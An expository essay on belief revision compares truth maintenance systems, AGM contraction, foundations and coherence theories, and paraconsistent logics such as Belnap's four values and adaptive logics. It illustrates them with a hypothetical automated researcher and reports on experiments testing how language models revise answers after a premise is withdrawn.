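A truth maintenance system can retract dependent results only because it has stored a justification for each one. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational reasoner needs such records. According to a *foundations theory*, a reasoner should hold a derived belief only while it has a good, noncircular justification that leads back to basic beliefs. According to a *coherence theory*, it should keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, however it acquired that belief, until it has a positive reason to give it up. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) treats truth maintenance systems as the main example of the foundations approach and the AGM theory as that of the coherence approach.

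### A conclusion that has lost its last support

Suppose the researcher checks benchmark D, finds leaked test questions and gives up p1. Its conclusion c1, that method M beats the baseline, now rests only on p3, the premise that a separate replication favoured M. Then the other laboratory withdraws its replication because it can't find the raw data.

A truth maintenance system then drops c1 along with p3, but AGM contraction of a closed belief set can go either way. Because the set contains p3, it also contains two weaker statements:

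- "p3 or c1", which amounts to "if no replication favoured M, M still beats the baseline"
- "p3 or not-c1", which amounts to "if no replication favoured M, M does not beat the baseline"

Together, "p3 or c1" and "p3 or not-c1" imply p3, so the researcher has to give up at least one of them. It keeps the conditional "if p3, then c1" either way, because that conditional can't help to prove p3. If it also keeps "p3 or c1", it must keep c1, which follows whether or not p3 is true. The researcher therefore keeps c1 exactly when "p3 or c1" is more entrenched than "p3 or not-c1".

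Doyle recounts an example from Gärdenfors with the same structure. Someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, then gives up the belief about the rain. Under a sensible ranking, they also give up the belief about the hat if rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, but keep it if he wears the hat in any weather. By the same standard, the researcher should drop c1, but the AGM postulates permit either ranking. The researcher would have to drop c1 only if their belief base left out derived conclusions.

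Keeping c1 is consistent, but consistency is a weak test of whether beliefs fit together. In *Coherentist Contraction*, Hansson imagines someone who believes both that they posted a letter to a colleague and that the colleague has read it. If they gave up the first belief and kept the second, they would not contradict themselves, but the remaining belief would be hard to make sense of. A coherence theorist could also require, for instance, that beliefs explain one another, but c1 might meet that requirement too. If five later projects assumed that M works, c1 helps explain the researcher's results, even if none of those projects tested M.

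### Harman's argument from clutter

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, quotes his advice to "not clutter one's mind with a lot of unimportant matters". To follow a foundations theory, people would have to remember a huge number of things they once saw or heard and every step they took from there, which they don't. Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book that Harman concluded a foundations theory would have us abandon most of our beliefs, which is implausible.

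As Feldman summarizes Harman's rule, people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Under this rule, the researcher may well have to drop c1, since it knows that c1 rested on p3 and that p3 is gone. But it knows this only because it kept the justification. Harman's theory and the foundations theory differ most clearly when the reasoner has forgotten its reasons for a belief, and much less when it remembers them and learns that they have failed.

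Feldman objects that Harman overlooked a third possibility, which is that people who forget their original justification for a belief often acquire a new one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He thought a belief that next Sunday would be sunny would be unjustified if he had neither a forecast nor any record of being right about such things. A foundations theorist can therefore let people keep most of their beliefs, but not all.

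Harman also drew on psychological experiments in which people kept beliefs after losing the evidence for them. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two such experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were told that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then explained that they had fixed these scores in advance, at random. The participants understood this, yet the false scores kept influencing how they rated their own ability. Harman took experiments like these to show that people don't keep track of which beliefs support which.

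Another explanation, from *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, is that people spontaneously invent causes for what they have heard and remember them after the original claim is withdrawn. A participant with a high score might have decided that she was good at reading people because she had many close friends. She would then have a second reason for the belief, which would remain after the score was retracted. A truth maintenance system would check where that reason came from. It would remove the reason if she had inferred it from the score, but keep it as weak independent support if she really does have many close friends.

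People can also do better with help. Ross and colleagues found that describing the perseverance effect to participants generally removed their mistaken self-assessments. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, standard debriefings sometimes failed, but participants' beliefs returned to baseline after they read full corrections and had to affirm that the material was false. The experiments therefore show what people tend to do without such help. They don't establish that this tendency is rational, and a designer who could avoid it would have no obvious reason to copy it.

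### Gärdenfors on economy and hidden reasons

Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and has too little benefit. People seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody checked. He saw little point in dropping a belief that has caused no trouble just because its original justification is gone.

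*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates contraction with a faulty measuring instrument. When we discover the fault, we learn that our reasons for some beliefs are invalid, so we must give those beliefs up. A reasoner that had not recorded which beliefs came from the instrument would not know which ones to give up.

Gärdenfors thought that the entrenchment ranking might supply this information. He adapted a definition from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, under which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first also removes the second. In symbols, α is a reason for β when the reasoner believes both and (α ∨ β) ≤ α. A reasoner with the ranking could then work out its reasons without storing them separately. Gärdenfors acknowledged that the definition allows circles, in which α is a reason for β, β for γ, and γ for α, so it doesn't trace beliefs back to foundations,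 and he hoped that someone would find a better one.

### Doyle's replies

Doyle answered that a useful program need not reason as people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons better. He also pointed out that Harman and Gärdenfors used "conservatism" in different senses. Gärdenfors meant changing as little as possible, which truth maintenance systems also try to do when they relabel nodes. Harman meant that a belief should persist until someone has a reason to doubt it, and a programmer can add that rule to a truth maintenance system. When c1 first comes IN, the program gives it an extra justification with an empty in-list and an out-list containing only "someone has directly challenged c1", so c1 stays IN if p3 later goes OUT.

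This reply turns a dispute about rationality into a choice about which default justifications to record. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* went further and proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. The proof doesn't settle whether to keep c1, because a programmer can build either kind of system to keep it or drop it. A researcher that gave every conclusion the extra justification would never drop one merely for losing its original support, which would defeat much of the purpose of recording reasons.

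Doyle noted that Gärdenfors had not compared the computing time the two approaches need. If no justification has an out-list, updating the labels takes at most time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With out-lists, it can take exponential time. Revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking can also take exponential time, and the ranking must change to reflect new inferences. If a ranking did capture everything in the justifications, a program could translate the justifications into a ranking and use that to revise. Revising by rankings therefore could not be easier than revising by justifications, unless the translation took most of the computing time. This argument undermines Gärdenfors's claim but doesn't prove the opposite, because Doyle gave no exact figure for the time needed to update a ranking.

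Rankings also lose information. Before the researcher gave up p1, it could have given up any one of its three premises and kept c1, so none of them was a reason for c1 by Spohn's definition. Doyle makes the same point with two independent statements that each imply a third. A truth maintenance system can show that c1 would regain its support if the other laboratory found its data, but a ranking can't, because it puts every statement outside the belief set at the bottom.

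A further difficulty is that people judge entrenchment by several criteria, including how recent a belief is, how long it has stood, how probable it is and how much authority its source has. These criteria often conflict, and some don't rank every pair of beliefs. Combining them into one ranking is like combining voters' preferences, and Doyle cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of doing so meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Recording justifications doesn't remove this problem, because a truth maintenance system still needs some basis for choosing which belief to give up after a contradiction.

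### Pollock's criticism of the AGM postulates

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, the philosopher John Pollock and his co-author Gillies argue that belief revision theorists start with too little information, because a set of beliefs and their logical relations isn't enough to determine a revision. They start instead from a theory of reasons, which Pollock built into a program called OSCAR. It records every argument the reasoner has constructed, beginning with perceptions, and every *defeater*, a consideration that counts against a step in an argument. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link between the grounds and the conclusion. If an object looks red, learning that it is under red light undercuts the inference that it is red, but doesn't suggest that it is some other colour.

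Undercutting is a problem for Vacuity, the AGM postulate that a reasoner keeps all its beliefs when new information is compatible with them. "The raw data are missing" is compatible with p3, since the replication may still have favoured M. If the researcher had no earlier opinion about the data, Vacuity requires it to keep p3. It can still contract by p3 as a separate step, but the postulates don't require it to. In OSCAR, the missing data could undercut the inference from the laboratory's report to p3, and p3 would lose its support without a separate decision.

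Pollock and Gillies also describe two equally trusted people, Smith and Jones, who each call the other a liar. A sensible listener believes neither accusation. But if Smith then says that it is raining, the listener shouldn't believe that either. The listener doesn't believe that Smith is a liar, but the accusation still blocks the inference that it is raining. A list of the listener's beliefs therefore omits something that affects what the listener should believe later. Similarly, if an automated researcher has two projects and each produced a report of a fault in the other's scoring script, the researcher should be wary of new results from either.

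How a reasoner learns something also affects how it should revise its beliefs. The researcher might find the leak in D by comparing files, or hear from D's maintainers that someone had posted all their benchmarks online. Either way it learns that D contains training data, but the maintainers' report also casts doubt on results from their other benchmarks. Pollock and Gillies conclude that the input to a revision should be a whole argument. They add that anyone with a sufficiently detailed theory of reasons can apply it directly and doesn't need abstract postulates.

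That is true only if the detailed theory is right, and OSCAR's rules are open to question. An argument in OSCAR is as strong as its weakest part, and a conclusion with several arguments is as strong as the best of them. A conclusion that needs 100 premises of strength 0.99 can therefore have strength 0.99, although 100 independent premises that are each 99% likely to be true are probably not all true. A second replication of M would also add nothing to c1 unless it was stronger than the first. General postulates remain useful for testing such systems, because a programmer can use them to check whether detailed rules have consequences that nobody would accept.

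### Which arguments apply to a machine

Harman's clutter argument depends on the limits of human memory. Millgram points out that keeping reasons is hard for people in practice but easy to program. A million justifications of one kilobyte each take up one gigabyte. Measuring coherence may be much harder than storing reasons. If beliefs cohere better when they support each other more reliably, a program has to calculate the probability that support reaches one belief from another along at least one of many fallible paths. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. The comparison is tentative because Harman never defined coherence exactly, and an approximation might be good enough.

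Language models still face a form of the clutter problem, because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. When space is short, Harman would advise keeping the conclusion and forgetting the grounds. But in Kwon's test with the shopping total, the model could usually correct only the memory that kept the grounds instead. A developer can also store justifications in a separate database that the model doesn't read until a premise fails.

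Gärdenfors's claim that justifications rarely fail is less convincing for automated research. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts almost immediately. Even a low failure rate can make it worth recording the reasons for each result if hundreds of later results depend on it.

A more serious problem for machines is that a written justification may not describe what produced the conclusion. In a truth maintenance system, the problem solver reports each inference as it makes it. A language model, however, might accept c1 because its training text contained many similar claims, and then cite p3 because p3 was in its notes. If the training claims later proved false, no recorded link would lead from them to c1.

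An inaccurate record of how a belief arose matters less when someone can check the justification. A valid proof supports its theorem however the author thought of it. But results from two model sizes don't establish a general trend, and a model that infers one may be confident because of something it didn't record. For conclusions like this, a justification is better treated as an argument to test than as evidence of where the belief came from.

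Feldman's suggestion helps with older entries that have no recorded grounds. If 90 out of 100 similar entries held up when the researcher rechecked them, it has some reason to trust the next one. But Pollock and Gillies give a rule that more specific statistics undercut more general ones. If only 60 out of 100 entries held up after their sole known support was withdrawn, the researcher should use that figure for c1. It can then keep using conclusions whose grounds it has merely lost, while marking c1 as unsupported until it retests M.

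A complete record could also be too large to check. At one minute each, a million justifications would take a single checker almost two years. But a reasoner can record its reasons without examining them all, and tests of AI memory systems suggest that even partial records can be enough for repair. In a later project on large-scale planning, Doyle proposed revising part of a plan only when the expected benefit exceeds that of leaving it alone. Suppose a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a bad premise are wrong, and rechecking one takes an hour. If a wrong conclusion would waste ten hours of later work, rechecking is worth the hour because it saves two and a half hours on average. If it would waste only two hours, rechecking isn't worthwhile because it saves only half an hour on average.

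Harman's advice about contradictions also applies to machines, because their time is limited too. People who discover that their beliefs conflict may be unable to work out the best repair, and Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, thought that they should sometimes "acquiesce in the contradiction while trying to keep it fairly isolated". Doyle's original system similarly left a contradiction in place when it rested on no assumption that the program could reject. In classical logic, however, a contradiction cannot be isolated, because every statement follows from it (a property called explosion).

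## Paraconsistent logics and reasoning with contradictions left in place

Physicists have sometimes done what Harman advised. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons orbit the nucleus without losing energy, but the model also relied on Maxwell's equations, under which an orbiting electron must radiate energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that nobody used this contradiction to infer every possible claim about electrons, so physicists can't have been reasoning by the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything.

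In a *paraconsistent logic*, a contradiction does not entail every statement. Using such a logic doesn't require believing, as some philosophers do, that a few contradictions are true. The hypothetical researcher can be certain that its observation o (the gain is no larger at the next model size) and its prediction c3 (the gain will be larger) are not both true. It still needs to know which other conclusions it can use until it finds out which of the two is false.

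### Reasons to delay a repair

The researcher doesn't yet know whether p1 (benchmark D contains no training data) is false, p2 (the scoring script is right) and p3 (a separate replication favoured method M) are both false, or o itself is false. If it chooses wrongly, it drops a true belief and keeps a false one, and it might have to wait weeks for another training run to find out.

Some contradictions may also go unnoticed. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no algorithm can always determine whether a set of statements is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends a paraconsistent logic even for a computer that removes every contradiction it finds.

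#### The preface paradox

In 1965, David Makinson, later a founder of AGM, described a more basic reason for tolerating contradictions. An author has checked and believes every claim in a long book, but admits in the preface that the book must still contain mistakes, because long books always do. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the claims A₁ to Aₙ can't all be true if "at least one of A₁ to Aₙ is false" is also true. The author therefore has inconsistent beliefs without having reasoned badly.

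An automated researcher with 1,000 stored conclusions is in the same position. If each is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The researcher should therefore believe that at least one is wrong, but adding that belief to the store makes it inconsistent. The original entries may still be consistent with each other, since a thousand claims about unrelated methods could include ten false ones without any contradiction.

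AGM would require the researcher to drop either one of the 1,000 claims, more or less at random, or the admission of error, which is better supported than any of them. Neither change would improve the researcher's beliefs.

A common reply is that the paradox comes from treating belief as all or nothing. A reasoner can consistently give each claim a probability of 99% and "at least one claim is false" a probability of 99.996%. Probability also explains why arguments with few premises are safer than arguments with many. The chance that a validly derived conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A conclusion from three premises at 99% is therefore at least 97% likely, but with 100 such premises the lower bound falls to zero.

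The reply works for a reasoner that has good probabilities for its beliefs. But agents usually store sentences, and a researcher planning an experiment has to treat some of them as settled. Using probabilities also doesn't let the researcher postpone a decision about o and c3. The probabilities of c3 and its negation must add up to one, so the researcher has to judge how far to trust each before it can calculate anything else.

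### Belnap's four values

In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people, any of whom might be wrong. The computer marks each statement as told only true, told only false, told both, or told neither (Omori and Wansing, 2019, in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*). "Told both" describes what the sources reported, so the world itself need not be contradictory.

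Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves the other two values unchanged. The computer counts "A and B" as told true if it has been told that both parts are true, and as told false if it has been told that at least one part is false. It counts "A or B" as told true if it has been told that at least one part is true, and as told false if it has been told that both parts are false. These rules give the following tables, with A's value on the left and B's along the top.

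| A and B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | both | neither | false |
| both | both | both | false | false |
| neither | neither | false | neither | false |
| false | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| both | true | both | true | both |
| neither | true | true | neither | neither |
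| false | true | both | neither | false |

One surprising entry is that "A or B" is "true" when A is "both" and B is "neither". A source has affirmed A, which is enough to affirm "A or B". To deny "A or B", the sources would have to deny both parts, and none has denied B.

A sentence is told true if its value is "true" or "both", and a conclusion follows from some premises if it is told true whenever all the premises are. The derivation of explosion goes from p to "p or q", and then uses not-p to reach q. Suppose p is "both" and q is "false". Then "p or q" and not-p are told true, but q is not. The last step, called *disjunctive syllogism*, is therefore invalid in this logic, although the step from p to "p or q" is still valid.

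David Lewis gives the same counterexample in *Logic For Equivocators*, where the sentences that are both true and false are ambiguous. Ambiguity could easily cause trouble in a research store. Two notes on whether M helps small models may conflict only because M changed between projects, in which case neither note is wrong.

In the running example, c3 gets the value "both". If the researcher applies its inferences only forwards, from grounds to conclusions, then c1 (M beats the baseline), c2 (M's gain grows with model size) and the premises all stay "true". An unrelated premise u, that another method halves memory use, also stays "true".

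But suppose the researcher had already inferred from c3 that a larger trial would be worth its cost. This conclusion also has the value "true", because c3 is told true and nobody has denied the conclusion itself. The four values show that c3 is in dispute, but the researcher also needs the conclusion's justifications to see that the case for the trial depends on c3.

New reports can change "neither" to "true" and "true" to "both", but changing "both" back to "true" requires someone to withdraw a report. The scheme gets more complicated when computers report to one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains. One computer might report that it was told only "true" while another reports that it was told both "true" and "false". A server that combines their reports has to record one of 16 possible sets of the original four values. A team of AI agents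 that share notes would have the same problem, though a record of who reported what would contain all this information and more.

### The Logic of Paradox

In Graham Priest's *Logic of Paradox* (1979), every statement is true, false or both, with no option for "neither". Priest wanted a logic for sentences such as "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is untrue and untrue if it is true. A reasoner can also use the logic without accepting that any contradiction is true, by taking "both" to mean that it is committed to the statement and to its negation.

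The tables are Belnap's without the row and column for "neither". Disjunctive syllogism fails for the same reason, when p is "both" and q is "false". *Modus ponens*, the step from p and "if p then q" to q, also fails if "if p then q" means "not-p or q". Logicians can keep *modus ponens* by adding a different kind of conditional.

The Logic of Paradox is meant to help the researcher work during a repair, but it lacks disjunctive syllogism, which the researcher needs to find the mistake. Suppose the researcher accepts o and suspends judgement on its three premises. It knows that either p1 is false or both p2 and p3 are. It then checks benchmark D and finds no leaked questions, so p1 is true. It should be able to conclude that p2 and p3 are false, but in the Logic of Paradox this doesn't follow, because p1 might be both true and false. The inference fails even though the store no longer contains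 any contradiction.

A weaker inference remains valid. From "p or q" and not-p, the researcher can conclude that either q is true or p is contradictory.

### Adaptive logics

*Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, use this weaker inference to recover most of classical logic. The reasoner assumes that statements are consistent until it finds otherwise. When D turns out to be clean, the researcher can conclude, on the condition that p1 isn't contradictory, that p2 and p3 are false. It withdraws the conclusion if that condition fails.

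An adaptive logic has three parts. The *lower limit logic* contains the rules that the reasoner never withdraws, such as those of the Logic of Paradox. The *abnormalities*, usually contradictions, are what the reasoner assumes does not occur. The *strategy* determines which conditional inferences to withdraw when an abnormality appears.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five premises, which are A, "not-A or B", "not-B or C", not-C, and "C or D". The reasoning could go like this:

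1. From "C or D" and not-C, infer D, provided that C is not contradictory.
2. From A and "not-A or B", infer B, provided that A is not contradictory.
3. From B and "not-B or C", infer C, provided that B is not contradictory.
4. C now conflicts with the premise not-C, so withdraw D.

The reasoner withdrew D without receiving new information, because it had worked out more consequences of what it already believed. Steps 2 and 3 are also conditional, so the premises show only that at least one of A, B and C is contradictory. A cautious strategy would withdraw every inference that depended on any of the three being consistent.

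Contradictions about other subjects don't block an inference. Suppose the researcher also knows that either the network or the disk slowed a training run, and then rules out the network. It can conclude that the disk was the cause even while o and c3 are both in the store, because it has no contradictory beliefs about the network.

The disadvantage is that the researcher may not know whether a conclusion is final. For some adaptive logics, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every valid conclusion in a finite number of steps. For a finite store of simple statements, a program can determine whether a conclusion is final, though perhaps slowly. An agent that publishes a conditional result should therefore state the condition with it, as computer scientists did with theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

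### Reasoning from consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 that a reasoner with inconsistent premises should apply classical logic to consistent subsets of them. In their system, a conclusion follows if at least one *maximal consistent subset* of the premises implies it. Such a subset is consistent but would become inconsistent if any other premise were added.

This prevents explosion at a different point. One subset contains p and so implies "p or q", while another contains not-p. No consistent subset contains both p and not-p, so the reasoner cannot combine "p or q" with not-p to infer q. Disjunctive syllogism remains valid within each subset.

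With o taken as given, the researcher's maximal consistent premise sets are again {p2, p3} and {p1}. Adding the unrelated premise u gives {p2, p3, u} and {p1, u}.

| Statement | From {p2, p3, u} and o | From {p1, u} and o |
|---|---|---|
| c1: M beats the baseline | follows | its negation follows |
| p1: D contains no training data | its negation follows | follows |
| u: another method halves memory use | follows | follows |

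The second set implies not-c1 because p1 and c1 together imply c3, which o rules out. Under Rescher and Manor's rule, the researcher can therefore infer both c1 and not-c1, but not their conjunction. A more cautious rule accepts only what follows from every subset. Under that rule, the researcher would keep u and have no opinion on c1, which seems right until it has checked D.

The cautious rule handles the preface paradox badly, however. A store of 1,000 claims plus the admission that at least one is false has 1,001 maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one statement. Every claim is missing from one subset, so the cautious rule keeps none of them. Rescher and Manor's rule isn't much better, because each subset with the admission and 999 claims implies that the remaining claim is false, which lets the reasoner infer every claim and its negation. Counting subsets would help,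 because 1,000 of them support any given claim and only one opposes it. But counting wouldn't settle c1 in the running example, where one subset supports it and one opposes it.

### Chunk and permeate

Bryson Brown and Priest proposed *chunk and permeate* in 2004 to explain how scientists and mathematicians have used inconsistent theories. The reasoner divides its premises into consistent chunks, uses classical logic inside each, and lets only certain kinds of statement pass between them.

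Early calculus is the standard example. To find the slope of x², a mathematician such as Leibniz would increase x by a tiny amount dx and calculate

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = 2x + dx.

Dividing by dx requires that dx is not zero. The next step treats dx as zero and gives the correct slope, 2x. In chunk and permeate, the division belongs to a chunk in which dx ≠ 0. The resulting equation passes into a second chunk, in which dx = 0, but the statement "dx ≠ 0" does not.

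More formally, let Σᵢ be the premises in chunk i, and ρ(j, i) the statements allowed to pass from chunk j to chunk i. The reasoner starts with the consequences of each chunk and repeats one step:

Σᵢ⁰ = Cn(Σᵢ)

Σᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Cn(Σᵢⁿ ∪ ⋃ⱼ (Σⱼⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i)))

In each round, chunk i gains the conclusions that the rules let through from the other chunks, along with everything that follows from combining them with what it already contains. The final conclusions are those that eventually appear in one designated chunk.

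An automated research system could treat each project as a chunk and share only its validated results, which is roughly how AutoSci's project workspaces and long-term memory work. But a result can then reach another project without the premises behind it. Suppose the system derives c1 from p1 and p2 in one project, and a second project contains o. If only c1 may pass between them, the system can combine c1 with o in the second project and conclude that p1 is false. This is consistent within the second project, even though c1 was derived from p1. In calculus, the same method gives correct slopes, and mathematicians later explained why with the theory of limits. The system has no such explanation, and it would need to keep the justification for c1 to notice the problem.

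A reasoner can also divide its beliefs by subject. In a doctoral thesis, Samir Chopra proposed a model of belief revision that partly splits the reasoner's language, keeps classical logic, and answers queries with Belnap's four values. The model satisfies axioms similar to AGM's.

### Belief revision without explosion

AGM requires consistent beliefs largely because its underlying logic is classical. With a paraconsistent logic, the researcher could add o and keep everything else. This "revision" is really expansion, and it satisfies all eight AGM postulates except Consistency. If theorists drop Consistency because the logic tolerates contradictions, the other seven never require the researcher to give up anything.

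Priest argued in 2001 that a reasoner has to weigh consistency against other qualities that make a set of beliefs rational, such as simplicity. On this view, the book's author can reasonably keep the preface, since removing the inconsistency would mean giving up a well-supported belief for no benefit. The researcher has more reason to resolve the contradiction, because o and c3 lead to opposite expectations about larger models. The difficulty is that, like entrenchment, this approach leaves the reasoner to decide how much each quality matters.

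In 2005, Koji Tanaka examined how well the AGM postulates hold when Grove's ranking of possible worlds uses paraconsistent logics instead of classical logic. In 2017, Rafael Testa, Marcelo Coniglio and Márcio Ribeiro developed two AGM-like systems, one of which uses a *logic of formal inconsistency*. This kind of logic has a symbol, ∘, for marking a statement as consistent. A and not-A don't imply everything, but A, not-A and ∘A together do. The researcher could therefore use ordinary classical reasoning about statements it had marked.

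With a paraconsistent logic, an inconsistent belief set still separates what the reasoner believes from what it doesn't. The researcher can therefore add o to a belief set first, examine the conflict, and then give up o, c3 or both, as semi-revision does with a belief base. Testa and colleagues delay the repair but still aim to restore consistency.

### Martins and Shapiro's system

Martins and Shapiro (1988), in *A Model for Belief Revision*, combined a paraconsistent logic with the kind of records that truth maintenance systems keep. Their logic, SWM, is a version of *relevance logic*, in which the premises of a valid argument must have some connection to its conclusion. Each rule of inference in SWM also calculates what the new conclusion depends on, so the program always records these links. Doyle's and de Kleer's systems, by contrast, rely on a separate problem solver to report them.

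Every entry has an *origin set*, which lists exactly the hypotheses used to derive it, and a *restriction set*, which lists the sets of hypotheses known to be incompatible with those. If the researcher enters o as a hypothesis, the program finds that {p1, p2, o} and {p1, p3, o} are inconsistent (de Kleer's system would call them nogoods). Leaving out the if-then rules, which the program would list as hypotheses too, the entries now look like this:

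| Entry | Origin set | Restriction set |
|---|---|---|
| o | {o} | {p1, p2}, {p1, p3} |
| c1, from the benchmark | {p1, p2} | {o} |
| c1, from the replication | {p3} | {p1, o} |
| u | {u} | none |

Before combining two entries, the program checks whether either one's origin set contains anything in the other's restriction set. It will not combine o with the benchmark version of c1, but it can combine o with the replication version. The result has the origin set {p3, o}, and the program will not combine it with p1. The program can combine premise u with everything, so projects that use only u can continue as before.

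SWM's rules for "or", which *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* (Shapiro, 1987) sets out in full, also prevent explosion. The ordinary "or" allows the step from p to "p or q" but not disjunctive syllogism. A stronger "or" allows disjunctive syllogism, but to assert it the reasoner must already know that each part is true if the other is false. The truth of p doesn't establish this for an arbitrary q.

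Another rule keeps unrelated hypotheses out of an entry's origin set. If the program could join c1 and u into "c1 and u" and then split them again, the new copy of c1 would have u in its origin set. A later problem with c1 might then lead the researcher to doubt u. SWM allows the program to join entries with different origin sets but marks the result so that it can't be split.

Martins and Shapiro implemented a version of this logic in a program, SNeBR, which they describe as the first working assumption-based system. SNeBR doesn't choose which hypothesis to reject. In programs based on SWM, a user can choose to keep reasoning from hypotheses known to be inconsistent. The main limitation for current AI agents is that SNeBR records dependencies only for inferences made with its own rules. If a language model reads c1 and u together and writes a new note in English, no rule of SWM determines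 which of them the note depends on.

### Language models as sources of evidence

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as one of the unreliable sources in a system like Belnap's. For each simple statement, the program prompts the model to try to verify the statement and, separately, to try to refute it. The two answers together give one of Belnap's four values. The program stores each result so that the value can't change during a proof.

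The logic is stricter than Belnap's because it is designed to keep a conclusion's content within that of its premises. It blocks explosion at disjunctive syllogism and also at the step from p to "p or q", since q may introduce a subject absent from p.

The team tested the two questions on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers, using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models verified and also refuted about 30% of the pairs, and did neither for 11% to 20%. When the program counted only pairs that a model verified or refuted but not both, it scored about six percentage points higher than a method that asked for a single true-or-false answer. But this left only about 54% of the pairs, and some of the improvement presumably came from skipping the hard ones.

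A value of "both" may also depend more on the model than on the evidence. In a breakdown of one dataset by topic, the GPT models gave it 59% of the time and the Claude models 20% on the same questions. These models are old, so newer ones may give quite different figures.

In a second test, Allen and colleagues built a store of 200 facts about medicines and 28 rules, some of them deliberately wrong. The program derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as non-addictive. The rest of the store remained usable. The process took under 13 minutes, almost all of it waiting for the language model.

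The test shows that a model can expose false rules about a subject it already knows, but it is less encouraging for new research. Allen and colleagues expect a model to answer "neither" about an unfamiliar name such as "compound7", and it would probably do the same for method M, which exists only in the researcher's notes. The model could still catch a new claim that conflicted with established knowledge, but not one that was wrong only about M.

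Another proposal, *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026), replaces the four values with three separate numbers for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, which don't have to add up to one. A model could then report strong evidence both for and against a claim.

### False premises that cause no contradiction

The main objection to relying on these logics is that most errors spread through ordinary inference rather than explosion. Suppose p1 is false because test questions leaked into the training data, and the researcher never trains the larger model. Its store contains no contradiction, but the researcher still derives c2 from p1 and c1, then c3 from c2. Every logic described here allows those steps as readily as classical logic does. Allen and colleagues accept that if the language model gives a definite but wrong answer, their own system draws unsound conclusions from it, as it would from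 any false fact.

A contradiction doesn't necessarily stop the researcher from drawing new conclusions from the false premise either. If inferences run only forwards, p1 still has the value "true" in the four-valued store after the researcher observes o. The researcher could then use p1 to conclude that some other method also beats the baseline on D. If it accepted only what followed from every maximal consistent subset, it couldn't use p1 yet, because p2, p3 and o together imply that p1 is false.

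Defenders can reply that these logics are meant as a temporary measure. Shapiro says a value of "both" is usually a sign of a problem in the database, and recommends relevance logic to keep the contradiction from contaminating everything else "until the problem is resolved". This is a good answer for a theorem prover, which might otherwise return nonsense to every query. It is weaker for a language model, which doesn't derive arbitrary statements from a contradiction anyway. These methods could still help a language-model agent decide which entries to keep using.

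Delaying the revision helps only if somebody uses the time to look for the error, because each round of work can add more conclusions to recheck. The researcher can avoid most of this rechecking by continuing to use u, marking anything new it derives from c1 as provisional, and building nothing on p1, c2 or c3 until it has repeated the run and checked D for leaked questions.

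## Experiments on how language models revise conclusions in context

Belief revision theory, truth maintenance and paraconsistent logic all describe how a reasoner should handle a contradiction or a lost premise. A language model is not built to follow any of these procedures. It reads text, called its *context*, and writes what comes next. Its earlier answers usually stay in the context, along with the statements they relied on. When someone withdraws one of those statements, the model has no record of which answers depended on it, so it has to work out from the text which answers still hold. Experimenters can test this by changing one statement and asking the same question again.

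### Withdrawing one of two supports

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task. The model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one item, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The experimenters then withdraw the statement "B has priority" and repeat the question. The correct answer is still B, who has the highest score. A second version swaps the scores of A and B, so the correct answer should change from B to A after the statement is withdrawn.

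| Version | Scores | Answer while B has priority | Answer after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | A 7, B 9, C 5 | B | B |
| Answer should change | A 9, B 7, C 5 | B | A |

The models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. In more than half of the second group, they gave up a correct answer because one of the reasons for it had been withdrawn.

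This is a mistake because withdrawing B's priority removes a reason for choosing B without giving a reason against B. The right response is contraction by that one premise, and the other premises still imply the old answer. The model also had to name somebody, so by dropping B it adopted a false conclusion instead of suspending judgement. The hypothetical researcher would make the same mistake if it dropped c1, "M beats the baseline", as soon as p1 failed, even though the separate replication still supports c1.

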